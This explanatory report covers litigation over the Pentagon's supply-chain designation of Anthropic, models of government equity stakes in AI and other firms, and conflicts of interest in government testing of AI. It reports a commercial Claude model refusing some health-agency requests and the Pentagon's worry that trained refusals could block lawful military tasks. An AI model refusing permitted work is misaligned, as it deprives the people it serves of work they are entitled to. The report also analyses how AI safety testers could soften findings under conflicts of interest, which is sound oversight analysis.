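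Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth wrote that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael supplied it instead. His memo was dated the Monday after Hegseth's Friday announcement, so she inferred that officials had written the reasons to fit a decision they had already made. She held that the government had violated the company's free speech rights and denied it a fair chance to respond. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

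In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a majority that reached the opposite result under § 4713, the 2018 law. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority did not disagree with Lin about the older law, but it held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, shows that the majority read "otherwise manipulate" broadly enough to cover arranging or controlling how something works, whatever the company's motives. If Anthropic trains Claude in a way that could stop it from performing a military task, this can count as manipulation even though the company means no harm and cannot touch the model after delivery.

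The majority then asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It relied on the CDC refusals and on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. It accepted that the Pentagon had not followed the law's advance-notice procedures, but called the error harmless because a hearing beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's mind. On speech, it found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's advocacy.

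Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that § 4713 requires malicious intent, as § 3252 does, and that the Pentagon had therefore used § 4713 unlawfully. Some of the wording supports her reading. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often interpret the last item in a list in light of the others. But Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "adversary" in the earlier law, which suggests it wanted a broader power.

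The majority's evidence is weaker than its reading of the statute. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial Claude, so the refusals provide little evidence about Claude Gov. Anthropic and its partners also worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin's record on the operation showed only that an unnamed executive had raised a question, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

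The courts contradict each other most directly on retaliation, because both considered the same events. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February supports the D.C. Circuit, because it tied the designation to one contract term and Anthropic could apparently have avoided the designation by signing. But the government weakened this point in California when it argued that the risk of a tampered model would exist whatever the contract said. If signing would not have removed the risk, the refusal to sign cannot fully explain the designation. A contract dispute also does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop military suppliers from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The evidence is more consistent with a real disagreement over terms that officials then used to make an example of a critic.

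On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case.

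### Effects on contractors

Hegseth's announcement affected many companies besides Anthropic. Read literally, it barred a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded that no statute authorised such a ban. By then, several law firms had advised clients to reconsider their ties with Anthropic. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a rival model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. Because of Lin's injunction of 26 March, that estimate went largely untested.

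The surviving designation is narrower. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer directs them to in writing, and only from work done "as part of the performance of the contract". A shipbuilder might have to stop using Claude to write software for the Navy but could probably keep using it for payroll. It would also have to check its subcontractors and be ready to show that it keeps its Pentagon work separate from its other work. Some firms may find it easier to drop Claude altogether, which would partly bring about the boycott that the Pentagon had no power to order.

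It is unclear how far the Pentagon has carried out the exclusion. Earlier in the year it asked some contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, and it set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all activity involving the company. But by 19 October it had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contractor database, which Steptoe says is necessary to apply the ban broadly. Steptoe also notes that the department has suggested banning the products from certain systems even when the products are not used to perform a contract, which may go beyond what the law allows.

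The longer-term effect may be on other AI companies, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Mondaq warns that, under the majority's reading, ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can all count as manipulation if they risk disrupting a government function. A vendor could accept the "all lawful uses" term and still be excluded because its model refused a lawful order.

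### Testing and use during the dispute

The government's reasons for the § 3252 designation, as Lin describes them, include no finding by CAISI or the NSA. She called the record "slim". Besides Michael's memo, it contained a preliminary report from a private vendor, dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. Lin found that the report offered no evidence of the supposed risks.

This gap is striking because a test could have helped settle the main factual question. Evaluators could have given Claude Gov several hundred lawful military tasks, including some close to the two restrictions, and counted how often it refused. The Pentagon already had much of what it needed for this, because the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work before it goes into use. The government introduced no evidence that this testing was inadequate. It said it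 was auditing its Anthropic software for malicious changes, but never claimed to have found any. Good results from a refusal test would have been better evidence than an incident at a health agency, though they would not have ruled out a rare refusal in combat.

The Pentagon had Michael's office write the risk assessment, which made it less likely that testers' views would be considered. The under secretary for intelligence oversees the department's intelligence agencies, so an assessment from that office might have drawn on the NSA's experts. Michael's office said it had taken over such assessments for AI because of its expertise. But Michael also oversees the CDAO, which buys the models, and he was negotiating with Anthropic while assessing its risk.

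Meanwhile, other parts of the government went on working with Anthropic. The company announced its Mythos model on 7 April after briefing senior officials on it, and ten days later Amodei discussed possible cooperation with the White House. According to news reports that Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing to let agencies use Mythos, and the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it. Her injunction had lifted Trump's general ban by then, but it did not cover the § 4713 designation. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so if the reports are right, one part of the department was adopting a new Anthropic model while another was removing the company's products as a security risk.

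CAISI's relationship with Anthropic also survived. Their testing agreement still stood in May, and CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 included scores for Mythos Preview. CAISI probably ran those tests after the designations, given when Anthropic announced the model. It makes sense to keep testing a model the military will not buy, because criminals and foreign governments may still get hold of it. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June. There is no sign that it consulted CAISI first, which is harder to explain. Trump had signed the June order, which relies on the NSA's judgement of such models, only a day earlier.

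### What other vendors accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The companies in the May agreements accepted "lawful operational use" on classified networks, which seems to give the Pentagon what it had asked of Anthropic. The individual contracts could still differ in wording, and little of their text is public.

OpenAI may have obtained some protection in its own deal with the Pentagon, which it announced around the time of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff in an internal memo that OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost its government business, so the memo is better evidence that the deal included a safety layer than that the layer was useless.

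Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Technology trade associations also backed Anthropic, and told Lin that their members feared the same treatment without any prior findings or process. A vendor that has watched this case has good reason to accept the Pentagon's term, and less reason to say that it thinks its model is not ready for a particular use.

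## How public money reaches AI companies

The US government has been buying into companies at a pace it had previously reached only in wars and financial crises. The Council on Foreign Relations counted 43 deals, worth around $30 billion, announced since January 2025, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Most of the deals involve chips, minerals and quantum computing. The public record shows no stake in a frontier model developer, although several politicians and one developer have proposed such a stake.

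### Seven instruments

Buying shares is one of several ways a government can support a company. The main ones differ in what the company receives and how much control the government gains.

| Instrument | What the company receives | What control the government gains | US example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money it need not repay | Conditions on how to spend it | Intel's 2024 chip subsidy |
| Loan or guarantee | Credit, often cheaper than a bank's | Loan terms, until repayment | Pentagon loan to MP Materials |
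| Public computing facility | Time on government machines | Choice of users and projects | National supercomputing centres |
| Advance purchase commitment | Assured sales or prices | Terms of the contract | Pentagon price guarantee for MP Materials |
| Purchased shares | Money | Votes and vetoes, as agreed | 2025 stake in Intel |
| Donated shares | No money | Votes and vetoes, as agreed | OpenAI's offer of 5% |
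| Tax paid in shares | No money | Rights that the law sets out | Senator Sanders's bill |

A grant gives the government the most control before it pays out the money. A grant may also be too small to keep a company going. The Jervois cobalt mine in Idaho, for example, had a Pentagon grant but suspended operations when cobalt prices fell (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025, *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*).

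Lenders get no shareholder votes, but they can set conditions and expect repayment. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital can support up to $200 billion in loans and loan guarantees, according to *Inside the MP Materials Deal*, an analysis by Mason, Sainz and colleagues at the law firm Hogan Lovells. Its 33 eligible technology categories include cybersecurity, edge computing and several kinds of chipmaking. AI is not listed separately, so a model developer would have to qualify under a related category. The technology must also have uses outside defence, and most of the repayment must come from non-federal sources. With a guarantee, the government promises to repay a private lender if the company cannot. This costs the government little while the company does well, but it may have to pay during an industry-wide crisis.

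An agency that runs a public computing facility can choose its users and set rules for their projects, but it cannot control what a company does on its own machines. Frontier developers already own or rent huge data centres, so public facilities probably matter more to universities and small firms.

Some arrangements are not in the table. In 2025 the government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some corporate decisions, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In a deal that gives the government no ownership, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* noted.

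### Intel

The Commerce Department agreed in November 2024 to give Intel grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. On 22 August 2025 the two sides agreed that Intel would give the government shares in return for the money still due. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, puts the total at $8.87 billion for up to 433.3 million shares, or about 9.9% of the company. About $5.7 billion came from the grants, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence. The average price, $20.47 a share, was below the market price.

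The government's stake in Intel comes with no board seat, as SiliconANGLE's *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel* (2025) reported. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and any proposal the board recommends. It can vote freely only when a proposal would break the agreement, stop Intel from meeting its obligations under it, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. It therefore cannot normally use its shares to remove a director or change the company's strategy. This gives Intel's management a large block of supportive votes, and Intel warned other shareholders that their influence would shrink.

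Commerce could not sell any of its Intel shares for a year after the deal closed on 27 August 2025. It may now sell them only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks places the shares with many investors. This prevents it from selling the whole stake privately to one of Intel's rivals.

Two other terms of the deal influence Intel without relying on the government's votes. Commerce received warrants, which let it buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. Selling the foundry would therefore dilute Intel's other shareholders. Intel also placed 158.7 million shares in escrow, to be released as it receives the Secure Enclave money. If some of that money never comes, for whatever reason, the government still gets half of the remaining shares without paying for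 them.

In return, the government gave up several powers it had as a grant-maker. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing lists the conditions that the Commerce Department dropped, including project milestones, most workforce rules and the department's right to a share of each project's cash flow above a threshold. Commerce kept limits on Intel's expansion in certain foreign countries and on using the grants for dividends or share buybacks. As a shareholder, the government could gain far more if Intel recovered, but it had less control over how Intel built its factories.

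The investment has done well on paper. According to Mint, the stake was worth as much as $61 billion before a sell-off reduced it to about $41 billion. Whether the policy worked is less clear. Mallaby observes that taxpayers will not receive the gain unless the government sells, and that Intel has since cut about 15% of its workforce, although the CHIPS Act was partly meant to create jobs. A lawsuit challenges the stake on the grounds that the government needs Congress's permission to own part of a listed company. Intel had warned investors that the courts or Congress might undo the deal.

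### MP Materials

In July 2025 the Pentagon became an owner, lender and guaranteed customer of MP Materials through a single set of agreements. The company runs the only working rare-earth mine in the United States. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets for weapons, cars and electronics, and China makes around 90% of the high-performance magnets.

The Pentagon bought $400 million of preferred stock that it can convert into ordinary shares. It also received a ten-year warrant to buy more shares at about $30 each. Together, the stock and the warrant represented 15% of the company. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lent $150 million, and the Pentagon promised that every magnet from a planned factory would have a buyer for ten years.

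The Pentagon also guaranteed MP a price of $110 per kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main material in the magnets. If the market price falls below $110, the Pentagon pays the difference. MP sold the material for about $51 a kilogram in 2024. At that price, the Pentagon would pay about $59 a kilogram, more than the buyer would. If the price rises above $110, the Pentagon receives 30% of the excess.

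The Pentagon also gets part of MP's profits, Kannan and colleagues explain. Each year it receives the first $30 million of earnings before interest, tax and depreciation above $140 million, and half of anything above $170 million. If MP earned $200 million, the Pentagon would receive $45 million.

The Pentagon's control over MP Materials comes largely from vetoes. Mason and colleagues report that MP needs the Pentagon's consent to nominate a foreign citizen to the board or to make certain share and asset deals. MP also had to end its share buybacks and stop selling to certain foreign trading partners. To exit its investment, the Pentagon can convert its holdings and sell the resulting shares on the stock market. MP Materials (2025) has registered up to 24.5 million shares for this purpose.

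MP's share price rose from $30 to $63 within two weeks of the announcement. Much of the increase probably reflected the guarantees, so the Pentagon raised the value of its own investment by promising to be a customer. The promise also helped MP attract private money. Two banks committed $1 billion to the new factory, and Apple signed a $500 million supply agreement a few days later.

This deal would be hard to copy for a frontier AI company. The purchase commitments rest on the Defense Production Act, which requires the president to first find that American industry cannot reasonably meet the need in time. That is difficult to argue for AI models, since several American developers already compete to supply the Pentagon. Kannan and colleagues accept that a price floor for one company makes it harder for others to enter the market, but think the harm is limited because MP has so few American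 rivals. A similar guarantee for OpenAI would put its competitors at a much greater disadvantage.

### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI's executives suggested that each leading American AI developer donate 5% of its equity to an Alaska-style fund, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. Alaska's fund pays residents an annual dividend.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from the company's March 2026 funding round. In November, investors put in new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The same stake would now be worth $62.5 billion.

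The shares would help start what an April policy paper from OpenAI called a "Public Wealth Fund". According to SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026), the fund would invest in model developers and in other companies that use AI, and could distribute its returns to households. Another idea is to put shares in "Trump accounts", a federal savings scheme for children.

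OpenAI's donation alone would pay households very little. If the fund distributed 5% of its value each year, a $42.6 billion stake would yield about $2.1 billion, or roughly $6 for each American. If OpenAI paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to pay even that. The payments could become significant only if other companies joined or if the companies' value rose enormously. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would take part.

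Press reports of the offer do not mention votes, board seats or when the government could sell its stake. These terms matter more than the size of the stake, as the Intel agreement shows. The plan would probably also need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. The Commerce Department was able to use the CHIPS Act for Intel, but no similar law covers AI developers.

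### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June 2026. It would give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies. It covers any company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, including data centre operators and robot makers. Companies would have 90 days to pay the tax and to separate any other lines of business from their AI business.

The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, which opposes the bill, notes that the tax would have to be paid in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would therefore have to issue another 100 for the fund to own half. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. A company that failed to pay would owe a $1 million penalty on top of the shares, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable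 in equity*.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, one seat would be reserved for an expert in AI safety, and no party could have more than four members. The commission would use its votes to block decisions it considered harmful. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders also called for equal representation on each company's board. With exactly half the shareholder votes, the government could block any proposal that needs a majority, but could not pass one if all the other shareholders opposed it.

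The fund would start with about $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or more than $1,000 per person, according to Senator Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Half of OpenAI was worth only $426 billion at its March valuation, so most of the $7 trillion would have to come from other companies. The commission might have to sell shares to pay the dividend, which would gradually reduce its votes.

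Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. This is true in that taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but the fund would still lose value, and households that relied on the dividend would receive less.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described Sanders's bill, which did not yet have a number, as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, which may improve the bill's chances of a hearing in 2027, but Sanders would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, and Trump could veto it.

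### Taxes and payments

Anthropic has suggested a "digital dividend", in which the government taxes the AI sector and sends the money to Americans. AI companies would keep all their shares, and the government would gain no say in how they were run. This is simpler than a state fund, but the amount raised would depend on what is taxed. A company that was losing money would pay nothing under a tax on profits, but it would still pay a tax on sales or on tokens, the units of text that models process.

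Anthropic does not oppose public ownership in principle. The summary of Sanders's bill quotes Anthropic's proposal for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI". The company has also supported investment accounts for all citizens, with priority for people whose jobs AI might disrupt. Both ideas would give people money from AI, and they differ from Sanders's plan mainly in not giving the state half the votes.

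### Nationalizing companies that fail

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that the government take full ownership of both companies, but only if the market collapses and investors give up on them. They argue that a new model loses its value within months and that cheaper competitors are close behind, so the companies may never earn back what they spend.

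It would then split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, under congressional oversight. Public utilities would run the data centres and charge users regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would move to civil service pay.

The pay rule may be the plan's weakest point. Schneier and Sanders say that employees who object can leave for private laboratories, but the best researchers might do so. The government would then own models that, by Schneier and Sanders's own account, lose their value within months, and it would have fewer people able to replace them. The condition for the plan had also not been met by November, when investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. Investors were showing some caution, though, and OpenAI cut its target for that round from at least $30 billion to between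 $15 billion and $20 billion.

### What had been agreed by December 2026

No government stake in OpenAI or another frontier developer had been announced by the start of December 2026. Trump endorsed the general idea on 5 June, saying it would make Americans partners in the AI boom, but the White House published no terms. In November, Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* still described a 5% stake in OpenAI as something Altman had discussed. OpenAI has delayed its stock market listing, so the original listing date is no longer a deadline for the talks.

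By then the president was considering a stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models. He said it was "probably not too late", but told CNBC he worried that buying one might bring accusations of insider trading. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department was making deals in related industries. In May 2026, for example, it agreed to give $2.013 billion to IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computing, in return for shares.

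### Reasons for public ownership

The most popular argument for public stakes in AI companies is that the public should share in the gains. Mallaby notes that the richest 1% of Americans own nearly a third of the country's wealth and the bottom half only about 2.5%. If AI raises the income of people who own machines and lowers that of people who work, the gap will grow. Shares have an advantage over a profits tax because they can gain value years before a company makes a profit. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from natural resources that the state already owned or controlled. Senator Sanders replies that AI companies trained their models on humanity's collective knowledge. That supports some public claim on the companies, but it does not explain why the share should be 50% rather than 5%.

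Supporters also argue that voting shares would give the public a formal role in decisions that a few executives now make. This argument fits the Sanders bill much better than OpenAI's offer, because a 5% holder can rarely decide a vote. The government also delayed GPT-5.6 in June without owning any shares, so a small stake might add little to its existing power.

Security of supply was the strongest reason for the Intel and MP Materials deals, because the United States depends heavily on Taiwan for advanced chips and on China for magnets. It is a poor reason to own part of OpenAI, because the United States has several leading developers, and Mallaby doubts that it would matter much if OpenAI disappeared.

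### Reasons against it

Critics worry more about a government rescue because OpenAI loses so much money. The Information reported that the company's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, calls a stake in such companies "a bailout in a blazer". That description fits purchased shares better than donated ones, which cost taxpayers nothing at first. Donated shares could still lead to a rescue later, if millions of voters expected dividends from a failing company. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from paying for a rescue, but Congress could still pay for one with other money.

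However, a government can rescue a company in which it has no stake. In the 2008 financial crisis, the US government rescued the insurer AIG and the carmaker General Motors, becoming their main owner in the process, and sold its shares within about five years. A prior stake would make a rescue more tempting, but how much damage a collapse would do would probably matter more.

Public ownership could also favour companies that are already large. David Sherman of io.net, a cloud computing network, told Axios that a stake would give one company a "government stamp of approval". If every leading developer donated 5%, none would have that advantage over the others, but a new competitor might still be at a disadvantage. Under the Sanders bill, by contrast, a company that reached $200 million in sales would lose half its ownership, which gives a growing firm a strong reason to stay below the limit.

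Political leverage may be the most serious concern. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later, by Trump's account, he suggested that Intel give the government 10% of the company, and Tan agreed. The written agreement limits how the Commerce Department votes its shares, but it could not have protected Tan from the pressure that led to it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could lead to Chinese-style social control.

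A government stake could also hurt a company's business abroad. Intel earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and it told investors that having the government as a major shareholder might expose it to new foreign restrictions. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, expects other governments to demand similar stakes from AI companies in return for access to their markets. He also thinks business customers in Europe and Asia would reconsider whether an American model provider was neutral and whether their data was safe with it.

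## Conflicts of interest when one government tests, buys and owns

In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick oversaw the government's AI testing centre, discussed a public stake in OpenAI and ran the export controls on Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. According to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026), Lutnick wanted any shares from AI companies to go into a kind of sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put them into Trump accounts. Bessent was also helping to set up the new testing framework.

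A conflict of interest exists when a body's duty in one role is at odds with what it could gain or lose in another. It can exist without misconduct, and there is no public evidence that either man has influenced a test for the sake of a deal. Their incentives are easier to examine than their motives, and older agencies with similar conflicts offer some evidence of how officials respond to such incentives.

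### The evaluator's need for access

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, so its staff have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. They could soften a report without writing anything false, for example by choosing an easier benchmark or holding back a finding until after the release. The developer would gain sales and the testers would keep access to the next model, but anyone who relied on the report would be worse off, probably without knowing it.

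All five of CAISI's public model assessments concern Chinese models, which it can download without permission. An outsider cannot tell whether this is because its testers are afraid of offending American companies or because they are keeping promises not to publish results. Few developers would hand over a model without safeguards if the results were going to be published.

Developers have reasons to stay in the scheme too. A test known to be lenient will not reassure their customers, and the Commerce Department can restrict a company's sales, as it did with Anthropic. But that power also makes it riskier for developers to be candid with the testers. Mueller reports that Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, joined the officials who met Anthropic's executives about the export controls on 15 June. A company might reasonably wonder whether what it tells the testers will reach the officials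 who issue export licences.

CAISI would have a conflict even if the government owned no shares, because it is supposed to promote the industry it tests. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The money is meant to speed up "global adoption of American AI" and also to pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats. A report that an American model has weak safeguards would serve the purpose of testing but could no longer help promote adoption, and would harm it. The same request would cut NIST's total budget from about $1.18 billion to $854 million, not counting projects that members of Congress added. CAISI would be one of the few parts of NIST to gain funding, which gives its managers a good reason not to annoy the officials who requested the money.

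### The buyer's dependence on a vendor

A buyer is likely to resist bad news when acting on it would be disruptive. Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, even as Hegseth was calling its maker a security risk. If testers found a serious flaw in the only model that worked with a targeting system, the officer in charge would have to accept the flaw or lose the system, perhaps during an operation. Having several vendors helps a great deal with memos and slides, where one model can easily replace another, but less when engineers have spent months fitting a particular model into a weapon system.

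Dependence on a vendor can also bias a buyer against it. A department in a dispute with a vendor may believe bad news about it too readily, as the Pentagon arguably did with Anthropic.

If the government also owned shares in a vendor, it would have another reason to favour that vendor. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asked who would get a contract if the Pentagon owned stock in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price, according to the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*. Suppose the government owned 5% of OpenAI, and OpenAI bid $110 million for a contract while a rival bid $100 million. Choosing OpenAI would cost taxpayers an extra $10 million. Even if OpenAI's entire price were profit, the government's share would be only $5.5 million, so it would still lose money by favouring OpenAI.

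The calculation changes if the contract affects OpenAI's share price. At a valuation of $852 billion, a rise of just 1% would add $426 million to the value of a 5% stake, more than twice the ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 AI awards. A routine contract would probably not move the price that much. A large one shortly before a stock market listing might, because investors would expect more government business to follow. The incentive to favour OpenAI would therefore come mostly from a contract's effect on investors' expectations, and very little from the profit on it.

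Senators have acknowledged a similar risk in other industries. Their defence bill for fiscal 2027 would let the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries until 2037. The bill's list does not include AI developers. The Cato Institute points out that the Senate Armed Services Committee, in its own report, cited a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption" in explaining why officials who handle loans and equity need clearer ethics rules.

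### What a 5% owner would lose

Suppose the government owned 5% of OpenAI, and CAISI found a flaw that reduced the company's value by a tenth. At the $852 billion valuation, the loss to the state would be:

0.05 × $852 billion × 0.10 = $4.26 billion

That would fund CAISI for nearly 390 years at its current $11 million a year. The loss would be $6.25 billion at the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion.

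The comparison does not show how officials would behave, even though it makes the conflict look overwhelming. No tester or cabinet secretary would pay any of the $4.26 billion. The federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so the loss equals about five hours of its spending, and it would exist only on paper until the government sold its shares. By Mint's figures, the 2026 sell-off in Intel shares cost the government about $20 billion on paper, nearly five times the hypothetical loss on OpenAI. Federal agencies did not have to cut anything because of it.

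An owner that plans to keep its shares may even want strict testing, because a hidden flaw can cost more later. Suppose publishing the flaw now would cut the company's value by 10%, while an accident caused by the flaw would cut it by 40%. Hiding the flaw saves the owner money on average only if the chance of an accident is below one in four. A government should also care about much more than its shares. If the flaw helped someone shut down a power grid, the damage to the country could be many times the value of the stake.

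The size of the loss also depends on what else the government owns. If customers leave OpenAI for its competitors, the competitors become more valuable. If OpenAI lost $85 billion in value and other American developers gained $60 billion, a government that owned 5% of each company would lose only about $1.3 billion. Equal stakes would therefore give the government less reason to protect any one company, but it would still have a reason to avoid findings that frighten customers away from AI in general.

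If only OpenAI gave up shares, the government would own part of one of the five American developers it tests, and would gain if CAISI were lenient with OpenAI or harsh with the other four. If the talks succeed at all, it is quite likely that only OpenAI will give up shares. Mueller wrote in June that executives at Microsoft and Meta had been unenthusiastic about giving up equity. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee, both as a regulator and as a customer, and that owning shares gives the referee a stake in the teams.

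### When the loss would influence officials

The incentive would be much stronger if a falling share price hurt officials politically. Trump has treated the government's gains as a personal success, saying in June that he "should be a stockbroker" when he mentioned the Intel deal, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Under Bessent's plan, millions of families could also see the balance of their children's accounts fall. Voters would notice those losses, but not a cyberattack that a good test had prevented.

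The loss would also matter more to a fund whose managers had to answer for its returns than to the Treasury. If the fund held only OpenAI shares, $4.26 billion would be a tenth of its assets.

A bad finding shortly before OpenAI's stock market listing could lower the price at which the company sells shares, or delay the sale. An analyst told Reuters, in the report carried by CTV News, that a government stake before the listing could ease investors' worries about regulation. The Decoder similarly calls close ties to the government a political shield. If investors believe this, the share price will partly reflect their expectation that regulators will be lenient. A strict decision about a flaw would then lower the price both because of the flaw and because investors would no longer expect leniency.

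Before it buys shares in a company, a government can instead benefit from bad news about the company, because that lowers the price. This would not apply to OpenAI, which has offered a fixed percentage stake for free, but it might apply to a company that wanted payment. Mueller also speculated that the export controls on Anthropic could become a step towards government equity if Trump chose to press companies that would not volunteer it. The controls ended without any such deal.

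Distortion is most likely when it is easy to carry out and hard to detect. An official would risk a lot by ordering CAISI to change a score, because several testers would know the real one. Asking for another review or keeping a report inside the government would be much safer. Officials have already shown that they can do something like this. Mueller writes that they told CAISI to stop work while they implemented the June order, but The Wall Street Journal described only a pause in public reports, and CAISI's July assessments suggest that testing continued.

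An official might also have a private interest. Lofgren (2026), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, accused Lutnick of a conflict over a planned government stake in USA Rare Earth. The Commerce Department had made private fundraising a condition of the deal, and the company chose Cantor Fitzgerald to lead the fundraising. Lutnick used to run Cantor, and his sons now control it. In a separate letter, Warren and Dean asked the department's inspector general to examine whether Lutnick's promotion of data centres was helping his family's business. They acknowledged that he had given up his stake in Cantor, as his ethics agreement required, by transferring much of it to his sons. These are allegations by political opponents, and they concern minerals and data centres, not model tests. If true, they would weaken the argument that officials do not personally keep the gains, because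 an official's relatives might earn fees from a deal even when taxpayers lost money on it.

A government might favour a company for reasons other than owning shares in it. According to Mint, the White House reportedly lobbied Nvidia's board in November to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, although the government owned no part of Nvidia.

### Agencies with several goals

Economists have studied a version of this problem that does not depend on share prices or corruption. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort between two tasks. The employer cannot see the effort, only an imperfect measure of the results. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α₁ per unit of measured output on one task and α₂ per unit on the other.

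If an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other, the worker spends every hour on the task with the higher bonus. The employer can get both tasks done only by setting the two bonuses, α₁ and α₂, equal. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ has to be zero, and even a small bonus on the first task pulls the worker away from the second. The employer may then do better to pay a flat salary and rely on the worker's own willingness to do some of each. Another solution is to give the two tasks to different people.

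This could apply to AI. Officials can count the models they clear, the soldiers who use them and the value of public shares, but not the attacks prevented because a tester insisted on a fix. An official responsible for all of these will tend to prioritize the results that appear in the next progress report.

Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole adapted the idea to government agencies in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1999). Civil servants rarely get large bonuses, but they want a reputation that will lead to promotion or a better job. An agency's results reveal less to outsiders about the people who run it when it has several missions rather than one clear one, so hard work does less for their careers. In the model, adding missions can reduce total effort as well as shift it from one task to another.

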